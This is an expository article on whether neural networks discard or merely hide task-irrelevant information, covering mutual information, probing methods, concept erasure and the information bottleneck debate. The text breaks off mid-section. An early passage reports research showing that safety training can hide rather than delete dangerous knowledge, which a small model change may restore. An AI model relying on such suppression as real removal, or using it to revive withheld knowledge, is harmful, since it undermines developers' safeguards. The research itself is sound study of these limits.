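# How the training objective decides which information a neural network discards or hides

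## Discarding information and ignoring it

A neural network is a function built as a chain of simple steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable weights, usually applies a fixed nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. The numbers that a chosen layer produces for an input are its activations, and together they form the network's representation, or internal description, of that input. The readout is the part of the network that turns the representation into the output. In an image classifier, it is often a single linear layer that computes one weighted sum of the activations for each class.

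Training sets a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent uses it to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Supervised learning minimises the mismatch between the outputs and given labels. Self-supervised learning takes its targets from the data, for instance by hiding the next word of a text and scoring the network's prediction of it. Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward the network receives for its actions.

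Inputs nearly always contain more information than the task needs. A network trained to guess gender from photographs of faces, for example, also receives information about who each person is. Information that does not help to lower the loss is task-irrelevant. Training may remove it, so that it cannot be recovered from the representation at a stated noise level or precision, or hide it, so that it can still be recovered but does not affect the output. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen ask, "is task-irrelevant information suppressed, or just ignored?" Their experiments found some of both. Testing the outputs cannot distinguish the two, because a network that has removed a fact and one that hides it can give identical answers to every input.

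The difference between discarding information and ignoring it matters to anyone who reuses a network. Engineers often train a network on one task and then fit a new readout for another, which works only if the representation still contains the information the new task needs. The difference also matters for privacy, because some systems run the early layers on a user's device and send only the representation to a server, in the hope that it reveals less than the original photograph. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to classify faces by gender, then trained a second network to predict race from the first network's last hidden layer. The second network was correct 62.18% of the time, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common race. On another dataset, of 500 people, the same method identified the individual 33.65% of the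 time, compared with 1.42% for guessing.

Hidden knowledge is a safety concern when a developer wants it removed. Further training may stop a model from giving a dangerous answer, but if the knowledge is only hidden, a small change to the model may bring the answer back. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) conclude in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, from experiments on a very small network, that the absence of information from a network's output is not enough evidence that the network has forgotten it.

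### Counting what a layer keeps

The standard measure is mutual information. I(A;B) is the number of bits that knowing B tells you about A, defined as the average, over all pairs of values, of

log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ].

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would occur together if A and B were independent. If A is a fair coin toss and B is a perfect copy of it, I(A;B) is 1 bit. If B matches A only 90% of the time, I(A;B) is about 0.53 bits, and if B is a separate coin toss, I(A;B) is zero.

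One theorem about this quantity, the data processing inequality, does a lot of work in the study of representations. Let X be the input, T₁ the representation at one layer and T₂ the representation at a later layer that receives nothing except T₁. Then

I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂).

Anyone who has T₁ can compute T₂ by running the layers between them, so T₂ cannot reveal anything about the input X that T₁ did not. The same holds for any single fact about the input. Later layers therefore cannot recover information that an earlier layer has lost, and neither can any decoder attached afterwards, however powerful.

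### Two numbers and a readout

In one example, the input is two independent random numbers, a and b, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to output a, so b is task-irrelevant. The representation has two slots, and the readout multiplies each slot by a weight and adds the results.

If the layer stores (a, 0), it has removed b. The representation carries zero bits about b, so by the data processing inequality, nothing computed from it can recover b.

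If the layer instead stores (a, b) and the readout has weights 1 and 0, the output is still a for every input, but b is only hidden. A new readout with weights 0 and 1, fitted to the frozen layer, recovers b exactly.

Samanta and colleagues produced something close to this in a network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They froze the compression layer and trained the rest of the network to stop outputting one feature, B. Afterwards, the output for B had an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random input containing B above one without B) of 0.505, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They then restored one number, the constant bias added to B's output before the final nonlinearity, and the AUROC rose to 0.815. B's survival was expected because the compression layer was frozen. The experiment shows how small a change could expose B, although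 that change relied on a value saved before the suppression.

Between these extremes lies a layer that stores (a, εb), where ε is some small number. In a world of perfect precision the size of ε is irrelevant, since a reader can divide by it. So add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the slot. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes ε²/0.01, and the information kept about b is

½·log₂(1 + ε²/0.01) bits.

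This is the classical formula for a Gaussian channel. *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, by Guo, Shamai and Verdú, gives it alongside the error of the best possible estimate. The mean squared error of that estimate, as a fraction of b's variance, is 1/(1 + ε²/0.01).

| ε | Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits kept about b | Error of the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
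| 1 | 100 | 3.3 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 99% |

At ε = 0.01, b is practically lost, even though no weight is zero. Rounding has much the same effect as noise. If the computer stores the slot to one decimal place, 0.01·b rounds to zero whenever b is smaller than 5 in size, as it almost always is.

Removal is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that a network has lost information needs to specify a noise level or precision. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain why in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. In a noiseless network with smooth, strictly increasing nonlinearities, the mutual information between input and representation is infinite for continuous inputs and log₂ n bits for a dataset of n distinct, equally likely examples. In both cases, the value is the same for almost any setting of the weights, trained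 or untrained, because such a network can encode its whole input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations.

Language models behave the same way. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard transformer (the usual architecture for language models) with smooth nonlinearities almost surely gives any two different prompts different final states, and that this remains true after any finite number of gradient steps. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same final state. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all positions. Coarse rounding can break the guarantee, but at full precision a language model's state identifies the whole prompt, so strict removal of the (a, 0) kind does not happen.

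### What the gradient reaches

It is tempting to think that training must clear out b because b is useless. The gradient shows otherwise. Let the second slot hold v·b, where v is a weight in the layer, and let w be the readout weight on that slot. If the network already handles a correctly, its output is a + w·v·b. The error is w·v·b, and half the average squared error is ½w²v². With step size η, one step of gradient descent then does this:

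v → v·(1 − η·w²)

w → w·(1 − η·v²)

Once w is zero, no gradient reaches v, so the multiplier on v is exactly 1 and b stays in the representation for the rest of training. The loss is zero whenever the product w·v is zero, whichever factor is zero. The gradient on v also vanishes under losses other than squared error, because any loss computed on outputs affects the representation only through the readout. The chain rule therefore multiplies the gradient on the second slot by w, whether the loss comes from labels, covered words or rewards.

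Because w only approaches zero, some pull on v always remains, but it fades too fast to bring v to zero. For small steps, the two rules keep v² − w² constant. If v starts at 1 and w at 0.5, training ends with w at zero and v at about 0.87, so b is hidden at nearly full strength. Swapping the starting values sends v to zero instead, which removes b. Both runs have the same task and loss, and differ only in their random starting weights.

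Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, proved the general version for linear networks of any depth, assuming the irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated with the relevant ones. Each full gradient step multiplies a first-layer weight on an irrelevant input x by 1 − η·k·E[x²], where E[x²] is the average square of that input and k measures how strongly the later layers pass on that neuron's output (in the example, k = w²). The weight stops shrinking when k reaches zero. In networks where every input has its own separate chain of weights, they showed that full-batch gradient descent from random starting weights removes all m irrelevant inputs from the first layer with probability below depth⁻ᵐ, which is less than one in a thousand for two layers and ten irrelevant inputs.

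The proof does not fully apply to networks with ReLU, the common nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero. A ReLU neuron is active on some inputs and outputs zero on others, so errors on the relevant part may not average out, and a weight on an irrelevant input can even grow.

### What removes information anyway

Weight decay, a common addition to training, is the clearest cause. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, regardless of the loss. The loss gradient counteracts this shrinkage for useful weights but not for v. If each step removes 0.01% of v, it falls from 1 to 0.01 in about 46,000 steps, which corresponds to the drop from 3.3 bits to 0.007 in the table above. Beneventano and colleagues proved that weight decay shrinks the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs toward zero exponentially fast in both linear and ReLU networks, and that training without any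 such pressure doesn't guarantee their removal.

Randomness in training can also help shrink v. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and if the labels are noisy, the batches keep pushing w away from zero. The pull on v depends on w², which is positive whichever way w has moved, so v keeps shrinking. The effect grows with the step size and weakens with larger batches. In experiments by Beneventano and colleagues, networks trained with small batches reached a similar loss to the others but had much smaller first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs.

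Limited width adds a pressure that is absent from the two-slot example, where b has a slot to itself. When features outnumber slots, they must share, and b then disturbs outputs that count toward the loss. Under simplifying assumptions, Samanta and colleagues show that if B enters the representation along a direction v (now a list of numbers), it adds (σ²/n)·vᵀHv to the loss on the other outputs. Here σ² is B's variance, n is the number of outputs, and H records how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training shrinks the components of v that those outputs respond to and leaves the rest unchanged, just as in the case w = 0.

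They checked this by unfreezing the layer and training only the 15 other outputs, with no loss on B's output. The strength of B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated the run with B set to zero in every training input, the strength stayed at exactly 0.2, so the interference had caused the drop.

After the suppression, the network still held some information about B. A linear probe (a small model trained to find B in the frozen activations) did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.508, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees scored 0.718, down from 0.931 before the suppression. When the researchers added noise at a tenth of the original size of the activations, the flexible probe's score also fell to near chance, at 0.506. This is the (a, εb) case in a trained network, and whether B appears lost depends on the probe as well as on the noise. The network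 is tiny and its features are artificial, so these numbers can't be assumed to hold for large models.

Noise inside the network turns this sort of shrinkage into real loss, because anything much smaller than the noise stops being recoverable at all.

The direct method is to put a loss on the representation itself, so that the gradient reaches b whatever the readout weight is. Song and Shmatikov tested two versions. One trains the network against an adversary that is trained to predict the unwanted attribute from the representation. The other starts with the information bottleneck objective, which rewards information about the label and penalizes information about the input, and adds a penalty on the representation's mutual information with the unwanted attribute.

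On a set of scene photographs, the information penalty cut recovery of the exact scene type from 31.03% to 2.29%, close to the 1.37% expected from guessing, and lowered accuracy on the main task by less than two points. But on a task of recognising people in photo albums, the same penalty lowered main-task accuracy from 77.34% to 29.64%, and the unwanted attribute could still be recovered well above chance.

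For the gender classifier, the adversary lowered recovery of race from 62.18% to 53.28%. Song and Shmatikov then trained another network to transform the censored representation before predicting race from it, and recovery rose to 59.38%. By the data processing inequality, the transformation cannot have added information about race, so the censored representation already contained information that the earlier predictor was too weak to extract.

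## How researchers test whether information is still there

A network may still contain a fact that researchers fail to extract, because their method may be too weak, as it was in the first attempt to recover race from Song and Shmatikov's censored representation. Researchers therefore use methods of different strengths, from training a single linear layer to retraining the whole network.

### Usable information

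Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a version for limited readers. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach when predicting Y from X, where the loss on each example is −log₂ of the probability given to the true value. Let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest loss without seeing X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

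I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

This equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, but it can be far lower for a smaller family. Suppose a fact y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, r is an independent random sign, and a layer stores (r, r·y). A linear classifier extracts zero bits about y, because each stored number is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever y is, and no weighted sum of the two lowers the loss. But the product of the two numbers is exactly y, so a classifier that can multiply them extracts the full bit.

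If the next layer computes that product and stores it, the information a linear classifier can use rises from zero to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which makes its content far easier to use but adds nothing to it. The data processing inequality still holds for mutual information, though they describe the gain in usable information as a violation of it. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a computed feature can only make existing information more usable. A probe score that rises from one layer to the next therefore doesn't show that the later layer has gained information.

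Researchers estimate usable information by training a probe. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) subtract the probe's loss on unseen examples from the entropy of Y (the uncertainty about Y before seeing the representation). They show that the result is a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and Y. A probe can therefore show that at least a certain number of bits remain, but it can't rule out that there are more.

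### From linear probes to retraining

To fit a linear probe, researchers run many inputs through the frozen network, record one layer's activations and label each input with the fact of interest. They then train a linear classifier on some of the examples and test it on the rest. They keep the network frozen because further training could add the information they are testing for. Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues give this reason in *Substance or Style* (2023), where they froze image models to test whether a probe could tell how a photograph had been altered. A good score on new inputs shows that a linear classifier can recover the fact from that layer. If the score is at chance, the layer may still hold the fact in a form that a linear classifier can't use, as the (r, r·y) layer does.

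A nonlinear probe follows the same procedure with a more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees. It can find facts that a linear probe misses, as the decision trees did in Samanta and colleagues' network. But it may work the fact out from other information in the representation, so its score is weaker evidence of how the network stores the fact. A negative result still depends on the probe's size and training data. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) note in *LEACE* that, in the worst case, a representation could hold a fact in encrypted form, which no practical method could decode.

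Both kinds of probe choose from a fixed list of answers, which suits gender or tense but not a chemical procedure or a person's life story. A generative probe is a decoder, often a small language model, that learns to write out the answer from the frozen activations. If it correctly answers questions it wasn't trained on, the activations probably contained enough information to determine those answers. But the decoder can also guess from what it has already learned. Testing it with activations from the wrong question measures how often it guesses correctly. A wrong answer may mean only that the decoder had too little training to read the activations' format.

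Reconstruction tests whether a decoder can rebuild the whole input from the representation, so it covers facts that nobody thought to probe. In the extreme case, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts exactly. A less exact decoder fills gaps with whatever is typical, so a realistic ear in a rebuilt face proves little unless it matches that person's ear. Poor reconstruction is also weak evidence that information was lost. Decoders are usually trained to minimize average error, and leaving out a small detail barely raises that error, so a decoder may omit a detail that the representation contains.

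In the last method, researchers briefly retrain the network on some of the material it seems to have lost, then compare its progress with that of a similar network that never had the material. Faster learning suggests that some information survived in the weights, even if no probe found it in the activations. Related skills may explain some of the advantage, so the evidence is stronger if retraining on one part of the material also brings back another part. Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because the speed also depends on the step size, the examples and which layers are allowed to change.

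### Where the probe's answer comes from

A probe's success may come partly from the network's training, the input, or the probe's own training. To see how much the input and the architecture contribute, researchers run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. They often contribute a lot, because random layers scramble an input without destroying the information in it. A high score on the untrained copy undermines the claim that training put a fact in the network, but it doesn't show that the fact is missing from the trained network.

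For facts that a language model learned from its training text, the better comparison is a network that was not trained on them. Suppose a prompt names a person and the probe must predict where they were born. The prompt does not contain the answer, but a probe trained on thousands of names could learn that certain surnames are common in certain countries, and would then beat chance even on a network with no information about these people. The evidence that the tested model holds the facts is therefore how much higher the probe scores on it than on the comparison network.

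Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They call the difference between the probe's scores on the real and control tasks selectivity.

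| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over twenty points on the random one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

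Selectivity can also mislead, because a representation can help a probe predict random labels. The random tag depends on the word, and the representation usually identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which questions the assumption that representations cannot help with random labels, tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

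The control also has to account for any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position meant that such a probe would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels.

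Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort behind a score as well as the score. Imagine that two people have the representations but only one has the labels, and she must send them in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without any help, at log₂K bits per label for K possible labels. Both then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use the probes' predictions to compress the next block, and so on. The total is

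L = t₁·log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples shortens every later block.

On ELMo's word embeddings, its lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Description length gave the opposite ranking, since the real tags needed only 173 kilobits and the random ones 302. It also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. When they randomised the weights above the embeddings, part-of-speech accuracy was 95.7%, against 97.8% for the trained model, but the description was about 50% longer. A long description shows that information is hard to extract, but the information may still be present.

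### Facts the task cannot use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network keeps a property that doesn't help with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One training set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A comparison network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

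They then froze the networks and trained a small nonlinear probe to detect each property, with none of the probe's telltale words shared between its training and test sets. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its internal states:

| Property | Ordinary training data | Property made useless |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% |
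| Subject number | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Object number | 76.11% | 75.48% |

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on another task. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, the tense scores fell to 63.75% and 63.07%, still above chance and nearly equal.

The experiment has two limits. The automatic tense labels matched the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the data. Also, a property that never varies cannot interfere with the task, as when Samanta and colleagues set B to zero in every training input. Keeping tense constant therefore creates less pressure to remove it than letting it vary at random would.

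A second experiment let the useless property vary. The network judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter c into a random half of the strings. A probe still detected the c well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers did the task equally well but carried less information about the c, which is consistent with limited width pushing networks to discard information they don't need.

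### Testing for use by removing the fact

Probes could decode tense from networks that had no reason to use it, so a probe score cannot show what information a network uses. To test that, researchers change the representation and measure how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They fitted a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions it relied on from the representation, and repeated the process until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common class. They then passed the edited representation through the rest of the model and measured how well the model still predicted words.

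Deleting any directions may hurt performance, so researchers deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In another control, they restored the property as an explicit label, with some retraining, to see whether performance recovered.

| | Part of speech (12 classes) | Start of a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 92.34% | 85.12% |
| Always guessing the commonest class | 31.76% | 59.25% |
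| Word prediction, unedited | 94.12% | 94.00% |
| After deleting the property | 61.92% | 94.21% |
| After deleting random directions | 89.65% | 93.75% |

A probe could detect both part of speech and phrase starts, but only part of speech mattered for predicting words at that layer. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much deleting the property hurt word prediction. In these runs, BERT's input included the word being predicted. When that word was masked, as in training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for deleting random directions, so BERT may use phrase starts slightly in that setting.

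The procedure also deleted most of the representation. For grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 of 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Random deletions did more harm than targeted ones for two of three properties, so the method could not show that BERT used either of them. With LEACE, a more precise eraser, targeted deletions did more harm than random ones for all three properties, but the effects were smaller. Erasing part of speech (12 classes) lowered word-prediction accuracy by about 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study.

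LEACE rests on a theorem by Belrose and colleagues. It states that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average representation. One direction of the proof is short. A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average representation, so if those averages are equal, the average output is the same for every class. Under a convex loss, which includes the usual ones, variation around that average can only raise the expected loss or leave it unchanged. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the representation:

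r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

Here W rescales the data so they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's representation, while 20 rounds of the older method removed 360.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors under convex losses. In the (r, r·y) layer, both values of y have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing and a nonlinear predictor still recovers y perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even a linear score can remain informative under AUROC when the averages are equal. Suppose group A always scores 0, while group B scores −1 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise. Both average 0, yet a random member of B ranks below a member of A 90% of the time.

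If performance falls more after linear erasure than after random deletion, the network was probably using something that the eraser removed. If performance holds steady, the network may not need the property, or its later layers, which are nonlinear, may still be using it in nonlinear form. An edit can also hurt performance simply by pushing activations outside their normal range. *MANCE* (2026) is designed to prevent this by keeping edited activations close to those that the network naturally produces.

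Stronger erasers often remove more than the target information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) looked for a projection of BERT's representations of short biographies that makes the full distributions for men and women match, not just the averages. A nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 54.1%, close to the 53.5% expected by chance, but accuracy on profession also fell, from 80.0% to 54.1%.

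Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use reconstruction to limit such losses. They train a decoder to reconstruct the original representation from the erased one and the person's gender. If the reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is independent of gender, the erasure has removed only gender. On the same task, accuracy on profession stayed at about 74%, while accuracy on gender was near chance. Their proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the representation, which is not true of profession, and real training only approximates the ideal conditions, so they still tested the result with probes.

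*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that using LEACE to erase the simple form of a feature reliably made the feature harder to learn. The paper's quadratic erasers, which also act on statistics beyond averages, sometimes had the opposite effect.

### Why similarity is a different question

Researchers also compare representations without naming any fact. One method computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, for every pair of inputs. The resulting table shows which inputs the layer places close together. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers or networks by how similarly they arrange the same inputs. In its linear form,

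CKA(A,B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖·‖BᵀB‖),

where A and B hold the two sets of activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the arrangements match, apart from rotation and overall scale.

CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, so it can miss a weak signal. In the two-slot example with independent inputs a and b, the CKA between (a, 0.3b) and (a, 0) is 0.996, even though with noise of standard deviation 0.1 the first layer still carries 1.7 bits about b and the second carries none. CKA can also drop when no information is lost, as when b is multiplied by ten. The CKA between (a, b) and (a, 10b) is only 0.71. A large component shared by all inputs can similarly distort a cosine table, pushing every value towards 1 and hiding smaller differences.

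These measures show how a layer arranges its inputs, so they can reveal that training has reorganised the layer. To test whether one layer holds a fact that another lacks, researchers need a model that extracts that fact from a layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a suitable quantity, conditional usable information, which measures how much such a model can extract from one variable beyond what another already provides.

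### What each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Removed: no reader can recover the fact at the stated noise level or precision | A proof, such as a zero weight on the only path or a bound on mutual information. Without one, strong but not conclusive support comes from chance-level results with linear, nonlinear and generative probes and with reconstruction, plus relearning no faster than in a never-trained network. The same readers must succeed on a layer known to hold the fact. | The fact is absent from the output; a linear probe fails; CKA with a layer that lacks the fact is high |
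| Hidden: the fact is recoverable, but the output does not depend on it | Recovery on new examples, beyond what the control networks and the probe's own learning explain, together with the evidence for "unused" | A high probe score alone |
| Unused: the output does not depend on the fact, whether or not it is present | The output stays the same when researchers change or erase the fact in the representation, and a reader at least as strong as the later layers confirms that the edit worked | A failed probe; no change in output after linear erasure alone |

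## Does training compress the input? The information bottleneck debate

Weight decay, batch noise and narrow layers can reduce task-irrelevant information as side effects of training. According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, ordinary training removes this information from the hidden layers anyway, which is why networks perform well on new inputs. Researchers have disputed this since 2017, and much of the dispute is about how to measure the information in a layer.

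### The objective

Call the input X, the label Y and a layer's representation T. The information bottleneck objective is to choose the T that minimises

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y).

The first term penalizes each bit of information T carries about the input, and the second rewards each bit about the label with weight β. T depends on Y only through X, so T must carry at least one bit about the input for each bit it carries about the label. When β is below 1, the best T therefore carries no information about the input. Larger values of β make it worthwhile to keep more information about the label.

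T is a sufficient statistic if it keeps all the information X has about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The input itself is always sufficient. A minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic, so it keeps no more information about X than sufficiency requires. In the two-slot example, (a, b) is sufficient for outputting a, and a alone is minimal. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain, the bottleneck objective relaxes this ideal by letting T be a random function of X and lose some information about the label in exchange for a smaller I(X;T).

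### Fitting, then compressing

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed judging each layer of a network by this objective and argued that good performance on new examples requires compression. A network trains on only n examples, so a layer may seem to hold more information about the label than it does. In the worst case, this gap grows in proportion to K/√n, where K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;T), the effective number of states the layer can take. Each bit removed from T halves K, which gives the same guarantee with a quarter of the data. But the guarantee is only an upper limit on the gap, so a network that keeps many bits may still do well even though its guarantee is weak.

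Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured the layers of small networks during training. The inputs were all 4,096 patterns of twelve binary digits, representing points on a sphere, and rotating the sphere did not change the label. Rotation sorts the patterns into 64 groups. Identifying a pattern takes 12 bits, but identifying its group takes at most 6, so at least half of the input information was irrelevant to the label.

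Their neurons used tanh, a smooth function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin. They repeated the experiment with 50 random starts. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands of further passes, the measured information about the input fell, although the loss did not penalise that information.

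They attributed the fall to the randomness of gradient descent. After about 350 passes, the average gradient had become smaller than its variation from batch to batch, so the weights moved almost at random among settings that fitted the data. They argued that most such settings keep little information about the input. They believed this compression largely explained why the networks did not overfit, that is, learn quirks of their training examples that do not hold elsewhere. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the information about the label, which complicates that view.

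### Tanh compresses and ReLU does not

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019; first presented in 2018). When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the measured information about the input rose throughout training. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks that classified handwritten digits, using a different estimator.

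A single neuron is enough to show why. Suppose its input X is Gaussian with variance 1 and it outputs tanh(w·X). The binned output depends only on X, so its information about X equals its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of inputs that land in bin i. With 30 bins, the formula gives these values:

| Weight w | Binned information about X |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits |
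| 100 | 1.2 bits |

A small weight puts the outputs in a few bins around zero, and a weight of 1 spreads them almost evenly. A large weight moves nearly all of them close to −1 or 1, so the binned output has two main values, each about equally likely. As training increases the weights from small starting values, the binned estimate of information about X therefore rises and then falls. But tanh is strictly increasing, so the exact output identifies X at every weight in the table. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so the binned information about its positive inputs keeps growing with the weight.

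Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of batches causes compression. Networks trained on the full dataset at every step compressed about as much as those trained on random batches. The change from steady to noisy gradients also appeared in networks that did not compress at all. They also found that networks could perform well without compressing, or compress without performing well.

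In their last experiment, which bears most directly on what happens to irrelevant information, they gave networks some inputs that mattered for the task and some that did not. Information about the irrelevant inputs fell as the networks learned the task, not in a separate phase, even while the total information about the input rose. The total, I(X;T), is therefore a poor guide to what happens to b in the two-slot example, because a layer can lose information about b while gaining more about a.

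During the paper's public review, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that its mutual information estimates were incorrect, and they produced a ReLU network with both phases. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts the exchange and sorts 21 papers by outcome, citing a review by Bernhard Geiger. Six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

### Why the exact number never moves

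In most of these networks, I(X;T), the quantity both sides were estimating, cannot change during training, because a noiseless tanh network encodes its whole input at almost any setting of the weights. For the 4,096 patterns, I(X;T) is log₂ 4096, or 12 bits, before, during and after training, so any rise and fall in the estimated curve must come from the binning. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that similar problems arise with ReLU.

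Take a layer with one neuron and four equally likely inputs. Early in training the activations are 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. Later they are 0.10, 0.11, 0.90 and 0.91. All four values differ in both cases, so the exact information is 2 bits throughout. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins gives:

| | Early activations | Late activations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bins | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 4 bins | 2 bits | 1 bit |
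| 100 bins | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Exact | 2 bits | 2 bits |

With two bins, the late activations carry 1 bit because 0.10 and 0.11 share one bin and 0.90 and 0.91 share the other. Only the four-bin estimate shows a compression phase, which it does because the activations have actually moved into two clusters.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed the same thing on the original network. As they narrowed the bins, the curves flattened towards the full 12 bits. They also tested a network that recognises handwritten digits. Even when they recorded only whether each activation was positive or negative, almost all of 10,000 images kept distinct patterns. Yet the activations for images of the same digit were closer together in the later layers. A layer can therefore cluster inputs strongly while keeping nearly every one distinguishable.

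Clustering still limits what anyone can recover in practice. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the late activations above leaves less than 0.002 bits of information about whether the activation was 0.10 or 0.11. The difference within each cluster corresponds to εb in the earlier (a, εb) case.

The noise level is difficult to choose. Suppose a slot has variance 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, so the slot carries 3.3 bits. Doubling the layer's weights and halving the readout's leaves every output unchanged but raises this to 4.3 bits. Saxe and colleagues make the same objection with a family of linear networks that compute identical outputs but differ in mutual information. Information measured with noise added only for the measurement is therefore a poor guide to how well a network works.

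### Networks with noise or rounding built in

Goldfeld and colleagues got around the problem by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and testing, so that I(X;T) was finite and depended on the weights. Small amounts of noise barely affected performance. The digit network made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

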